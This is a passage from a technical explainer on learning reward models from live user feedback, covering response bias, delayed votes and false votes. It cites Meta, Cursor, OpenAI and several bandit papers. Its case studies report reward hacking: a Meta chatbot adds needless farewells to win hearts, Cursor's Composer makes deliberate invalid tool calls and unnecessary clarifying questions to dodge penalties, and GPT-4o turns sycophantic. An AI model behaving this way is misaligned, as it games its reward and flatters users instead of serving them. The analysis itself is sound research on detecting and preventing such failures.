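A click on "regenerate" is at most evidence against the first answer, because the user hasn't seen the second yet. If the user later keeps one of the two, the developer has a comparison, but it is biased towards the second answer. Adding a constant to z·θ for the order of the answers can correct for this bias, but only if users sometimes go back to the first answer.

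A user's edit gives a more direct comparison, because the user saw the original and chose to change it. But if the change is small, the two texts have almost the same features and the label carries little information. The edited text also contains a person's writing, so the reward model may learn to favour traits that the language model's drafts never have.

### Who responds

Suppose a share p of users prefer answer a to answer a′. If the two groups respond at different rates, ρ for those who prefer a and ρ′ for those who prefer a′, the odds among the recorded votes are

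[p / (1 − p)] × (ρ / ρ′).

The estimated reward difference is therefore wrong by log(ρ/ρ′), no matter how many votes arrive. If the true difference is 1 but users who prefer a′ are three times as likely to respond as those who prefer a, the estimate is −0.10 and the model ranks a′ above a.

Reactions to single answers have the same problem. Suppose an accurate answer satisfies 80% of readers and a warm farewell satisfies 60%. If one in 1,000 satisfied readers clicks a heart on the accurate answer and two in 1,000 click one on the farewell, the heart rates are 0.08% and 0.12%, so a model trained on hearts scores the farewell higher.

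A developer who knew each response rate could correct the bias by weighting every label by the inverse of its rate. The logs don't contain those rates, because satisfied and dissatisfied users look the same when they stay silent. The developer could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of users directly, as long as nearly everyone in the sample answers.

### Meta's model of heart reactions

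*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the heart reactions users can add to its Meta AI chatbot's messages by pressing and holding them. Meta chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14. The same difference in thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like a product may both add more hearts and come back more often.

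The training set had a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and counted a message without a heart as 0. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies every message's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Each label this rare carries little information. The slope of the logistic function at a probability of 0.1% is 0.001, so a message adds about 1/250 as much curvature as an evenly split vote with a feature vector of the same length.

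The reward model predicted users' behaviour well across ordinary releases. Han and colleagues averaged its scores on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten chatbot versions and found a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the result doesn't show that the score still predicts behaviour when a chatbot is trained to raise it.

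Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, but they used different weights for hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Heart rate | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
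| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, these gains amount to 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 7 to 187. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but one person may send many, so the true interval is probably wider.

The policy learned to say goodbye because people tend to click a heart when they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier reduced the bias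 against refusals only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

Meta trained the reward model on real users' feedback, but it did so offline from logs and then used the model to train the policy, so the reward model did not change after each reaction. Users clicked more hearts in the live test, but the drop in helpfulness and the needless farewells make it doubtful that the most heavily optimised version served them better.

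### Accepted code and lasting edits

Cursor's two accounts of learning from live use describe updates to the policy only. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

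0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A policy that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the main gain was fewer bad ones.

Cursor considered using a separate predictor of acceptance, which would have been closer to a reward model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. According to the analysis, Copilot scored suggestions using logistic regression on 11 features and hid any that scored below 15%. Jain guesses that this filter was trained to predict acceptance, but its actual target is unknown. Like a selection rule that never explores, such a filter gets no feedback on the suggestions it wrongly hides, unless the developer shows a few of them at random.

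Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, learns from signals such as whether its edits stay in the code. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but they give no sample sizes or error margins. Latency also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality.

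Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so they couldn't lower the model's reward, and the model began making them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call gives 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

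In another case, the model avoided penalties for bad edits by asking clarifying questions instead of editing. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. A reward model trained on the same logs would have learned both errors, because the logs contained no bad outcomes for broken calls or unnecessary questions.

Users' written replies can provide more detail than a click. Han and colleagues name JUICER and BlenderBot 3x as earlier chatbot projects that used feedback and optional written critiques from users to correct poor responses and fine-tune the policy. To use such messages in a logistic loss, a developer needs a classifier to detect whether each one expresses satisfaction, and any classification error becomes a wrong label.

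### Feedback that arrives late

A delayed vote is easy to process because the system can compute its gradient at the current θ when the vote arrives. Until then, the system chooses answers without that vote's information.

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, proves a regret bound that covers both late and false votes:

d(√T + C + D), up to logarithmic factors,

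where C limits the number of flipped votes. If delays are random, D is the average delay in rounds. If an adversary sets them, D is the square root of the total delay. The algorithm doesn't need to know which kind of delay it faces, but its recommended settings use the sizes of C and D. It also refits on every comparison that has arrived, so it isn't a one-pass method.

The bound measures delay in rounds, so the same delay in hours adds more to it in a busier product. With a million votes a day and an average delay of one hour, D is about 42,000. Ignoring constants, the delay term stays larger than √T until the product has collected 1.7 billion votes, which takes nearly five years.

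Delay also creates a bias if negative feedback arrives sooner than positive feedback. A programmer may reject an edit within seconds, while the evidence that a good edit lasted takes days. If the developer closes the record after an hour and counts missing feedback as negative, good edits receive wrong labels. Leaving out the missing cases doesn't remove the bias, because most of the early labels are then complaints. The proof of Lemma 1 requires the probability of each label, given the information already available to the learner, to follow the Bradley–Terry model. This condition fails when the arrival time depends on the label.

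### One verdict for a whole task

A coding agent may take 100 steps before the user judges the result. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect longer tasks to bring rarer and clearer verdicts. A reward head can use such a verdict by adding up the features of all the steps:

P(success) = σ(Σ φ_i·θ + b), summed over the steps i in the task.

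The gradient then contains only the summed features, so a failure lowers the scores of good steps along with that of the step that caused it. The reward model can still learn to distinguish the good steps from the bad one if the good steps also appear in tasks that succeed. Cursor describes the same difficulty in training Composer 2.5, where a single reward can cover hundreds of thousands of tokens.

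*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can learn when it sees only the sum of its rewards at the end of a task. At each step, the agent chooses one of K ways to change a language model's behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activations. Before each choice, it receives a "hint", a predicted reward for every option.

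The algorithm relies on the hints during a task and corrects them afterwards. If it used the same option at every step, the difference between the total reward and the sum of the hints measures that option's prediction error. The algorithm divides this difference by the chance of using the option throughout, which makes the estimate correct on average. To make such tasks common enough, it draws its random numbers once per task and reuses them at every step.

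The leading term of the algorithm's regret is √(KV), where V is the sum of the squared hint errors, each weighted by the length of its task. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in the worst case. A simpler method uses one option per task and ignores the hints, with regret of order √(K log K ΣL²), where L is the length of each task. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 tasks of 100 steps, 8 options and hint errors of 0.1, the simpler method's bound is about 41,000 and the new one is about 8,500. About 2,800 of the new bound comes from the leading term, and the rest comes from a second term that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

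Luan and colleagues tested an adaptive version with Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of coding tasks. It solved 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for the best fixed setting and 55.0% without adjustment. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 34.8%, 32.6% and 28.1%. That benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the adaptive version solved just two more than the best fixed setting.

The feedback came from automated tests, and the experiment didn't update a reward model or the language model's weights. The method could still suit a reward model. The reward model could supply the hints for each step, and users' verdicts on whole tasks could correct those hints. However, many users will leave without giving a verdict, which isn't a problem with automated tests.

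### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

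OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two reports, attributed the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May, explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

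Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose the reward for a flattering answer is 0.5 lower than for a frank one, and three changes each raise it by 0.2. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.3 lower, but with all three it scores 0.1 higher, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither report includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

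The checks before release missed the problem. The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the figures were positive. The live test and the new reward signal both measured whether users liked the answers, so the test was unlikely to expose a model trained too far toward pleasing users.

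OpenAI trained a new policy, tested it and replaced the old one for all users, rather than updating the running model after each thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a learned reward model converted these ratings into scores. The case is still relevant to continuous learning, because a reward model that learned continuously from such ratings would receive the same biased signal, and people would have less time to notice the bias.

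### How an update changes the next feedback

After an update, the system shows different answers, users react to them, and their reactions become the next training data. This loop corrects an error only if users' feedback reflects the error. For example, the next reward model will score needless farewells lower if people stop clicking hearts on answers that contain them, but each round of training will make farewells more common if people keep clicking.

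Past answers can also change what users ask. An assistant that flatters everyone may lose the users who wanted criticism, and ordinary regret doesn't count the questions they never sent. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, analyse this kind of effect for systems that choose among ready-made prompts and sets of model weights. They compare the system's total loss with that of the best single choice used from the beginning, and split the difference into three parts:

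- the loss from choosing badly among the available options,
- the loss from having too few options,
- the benefit or harm from the history that the system's own choices created.

In one constructed case, a learner has no regret when judged on the history it produced, yet it loses T − 1 over T rounds compared with using a single option throughout.

The study's positive result assumes that a choice stops mattering after m rounds. For 16 options and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 118 if past choices have no effect and 1,060 if they matter for ten rounds. The result also requires knowing how each option would have performed on its own history. A company could approximate this by keeping separate groups of users on one version each for a long time. In experiments, switching options less often improved results when mixed histories were harmful and worsened them when mixed histories were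 beneficial. The study's way of measuring regret applies to any system whose outputs affect its later inputs, though the study doesn't involve reward models.

### Over-optimisation across repeated training

Even with honest feedback, training a policy against a learned reward model can lead to over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then often falls. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons that would correct the error.

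Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether fresh comparisons solve the problem. They used a seven-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the human raters, and updated both the policy and a much smaller reward model in batches over four iterations. In each iteration, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the simulated raters compared its answers, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and then a new policy.

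The learned and true rewards moved closer together over the iterations, though the gains flattened after the third and some over-optimisation remained. After one iteration, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), but after four iterations it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

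The starting point of each new policy also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second iteration. Its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, as the reward models had improved too late to repair it. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

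This is a warning for a product that trains one policy continuously, because that policy never restarts. The experiment is small, with a 410-million-parameter policy, and its raters have no response bias. Fresh feedback moved the reward model closer to the raters' preferences. If the labels had come from hearts or thumbs, the same process would have moved it closer to whatever makes people click those buttons.

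A developer who uses the reward model only to rank drafts takes less risk. Picking the best of n drafts moves the output by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the policy that wrote them, which is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts. This limit holds however often the reward model changes, though drift from ranking doesn't have exactly the same effects as drift from training.

### False votes

Accidental clicks do limited harm. If 5% of votes flip at random, an estimated reward difference of 1 falls to 0.89, but the ranking stays the same. An attacker can do more damage by choosing which votes to falsify.

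Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow an attacker to see both answers and the true vote before deciding whether to flip it. If the attacker flips at most C votes, their algorithm has regret of order

dκ(√T + C), up to logarithmic factors.

With a million comparisons, √T is 1,000, so 1,000 false votes double the bound and 10,000 make it 11 times as large. A lower bound shows that the algorithm is nearly optimal. For the logistic function, a refined version removes κ from the √T term, but κ remains in the term for false votes.

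The defence is to give less weight to votes on uncertain pairs. In the earlier example, where the curvature was 100 for one feature and 1 for the other, a single vote changed the second weight 100 times as much as the first. An attacker would target such poorly covered directions. Giving those votes less weight limits the damage but also slows learning from honest votes in the same directions. Di and colleagues report lower regret than existing dueling-bandit methods under several types of attack. Their algorithm refits on past comparisons, and a one-pass version would need its own proof.

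For a fixed list of options without features, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) proves that regret grows more slowly than T as long as the total corruption C does too. Neither result protects against response bias. If users who like warm farewells are always more likely to click, the distortion affects a constant share of the labels. C then grows in proportion to T, and the bounds no longer guarantee that the average loss will shrink.

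### Checks on an update

Developers can test an update on comparisons held out from training. For a reward head with stored features, scoring 10,000 held-out comparisons takes about 82 million operations, roughly as many as the update itself, so developers could run this test after every vote. It would mainly catch errors that accumulate over many votes, since one vote rarely changes the accuracy visibly. Cursor runs its tests within Composer's five-hour cycle, so automatic checks needn't take days even for a whole policy.

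Such tests detect only the faults that someone has thought to measure, as the GPT-4o case shows. The tests also need to include answers from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of learned and true rewards moved apart again as the policy drifted further, and that average scores did not fully capture this mismatch.

Limiting the size of each change gives people more time to notice a fault. The evidence for this comes from policies. In Meta's test, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4% and avoided the repeated farewells, but hearts also rose less. For a reward head, the developer could cap how much any predicted reward difference changes in a day. None of the live-product accounts above tests such a cap. It would also delay good corrections. At 0.1 per day, correcting an error of 2 would take 20 days.

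In a staged release, a small group of users tries the new version first. The time needed to detect a change depends on how common the feedback is. If 0.1% of responses get a heart reaction, detecting a 10% relative change in that rate takes about 1.6 million prompts in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That takes about a month if each group receives 5% of a million daily prompts. With direct votes between the old and new versions, about 20,000 votes are enough to detect a win rate of 51%. A staged release can also give a false sense of safety when its measures share the reward's bias, as OpenAI's small live test shows. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in test phase for some releases, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement.

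A rollback adds no delay before release, but it helps only after someone has noticed the harm. OpenAI took about a day to restore GPT-4o. A system that uses a reward head only to rank drafts could restore a snapshot of the head and its curvature matrix almost immediately. The developer has to restore both together, because pairing an old θ with a newer matrix would make the old estimate look more certain than it was and slow later corrections. If the developer has already trained a policy on the faulty scores, the developer has to roll back that policy too.

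A continuously learning system can combine these checks by updating a private copy of the reward head after every vote. Users keep seeing rankings from the last approved version until the copy passes its tests. The computation per vote stays constant, but a vote doesn't affect users until the next approved release. Releases might come every hour if the copy only has to pass automatic tests, or every few weeks if the developer also waits for a live test.
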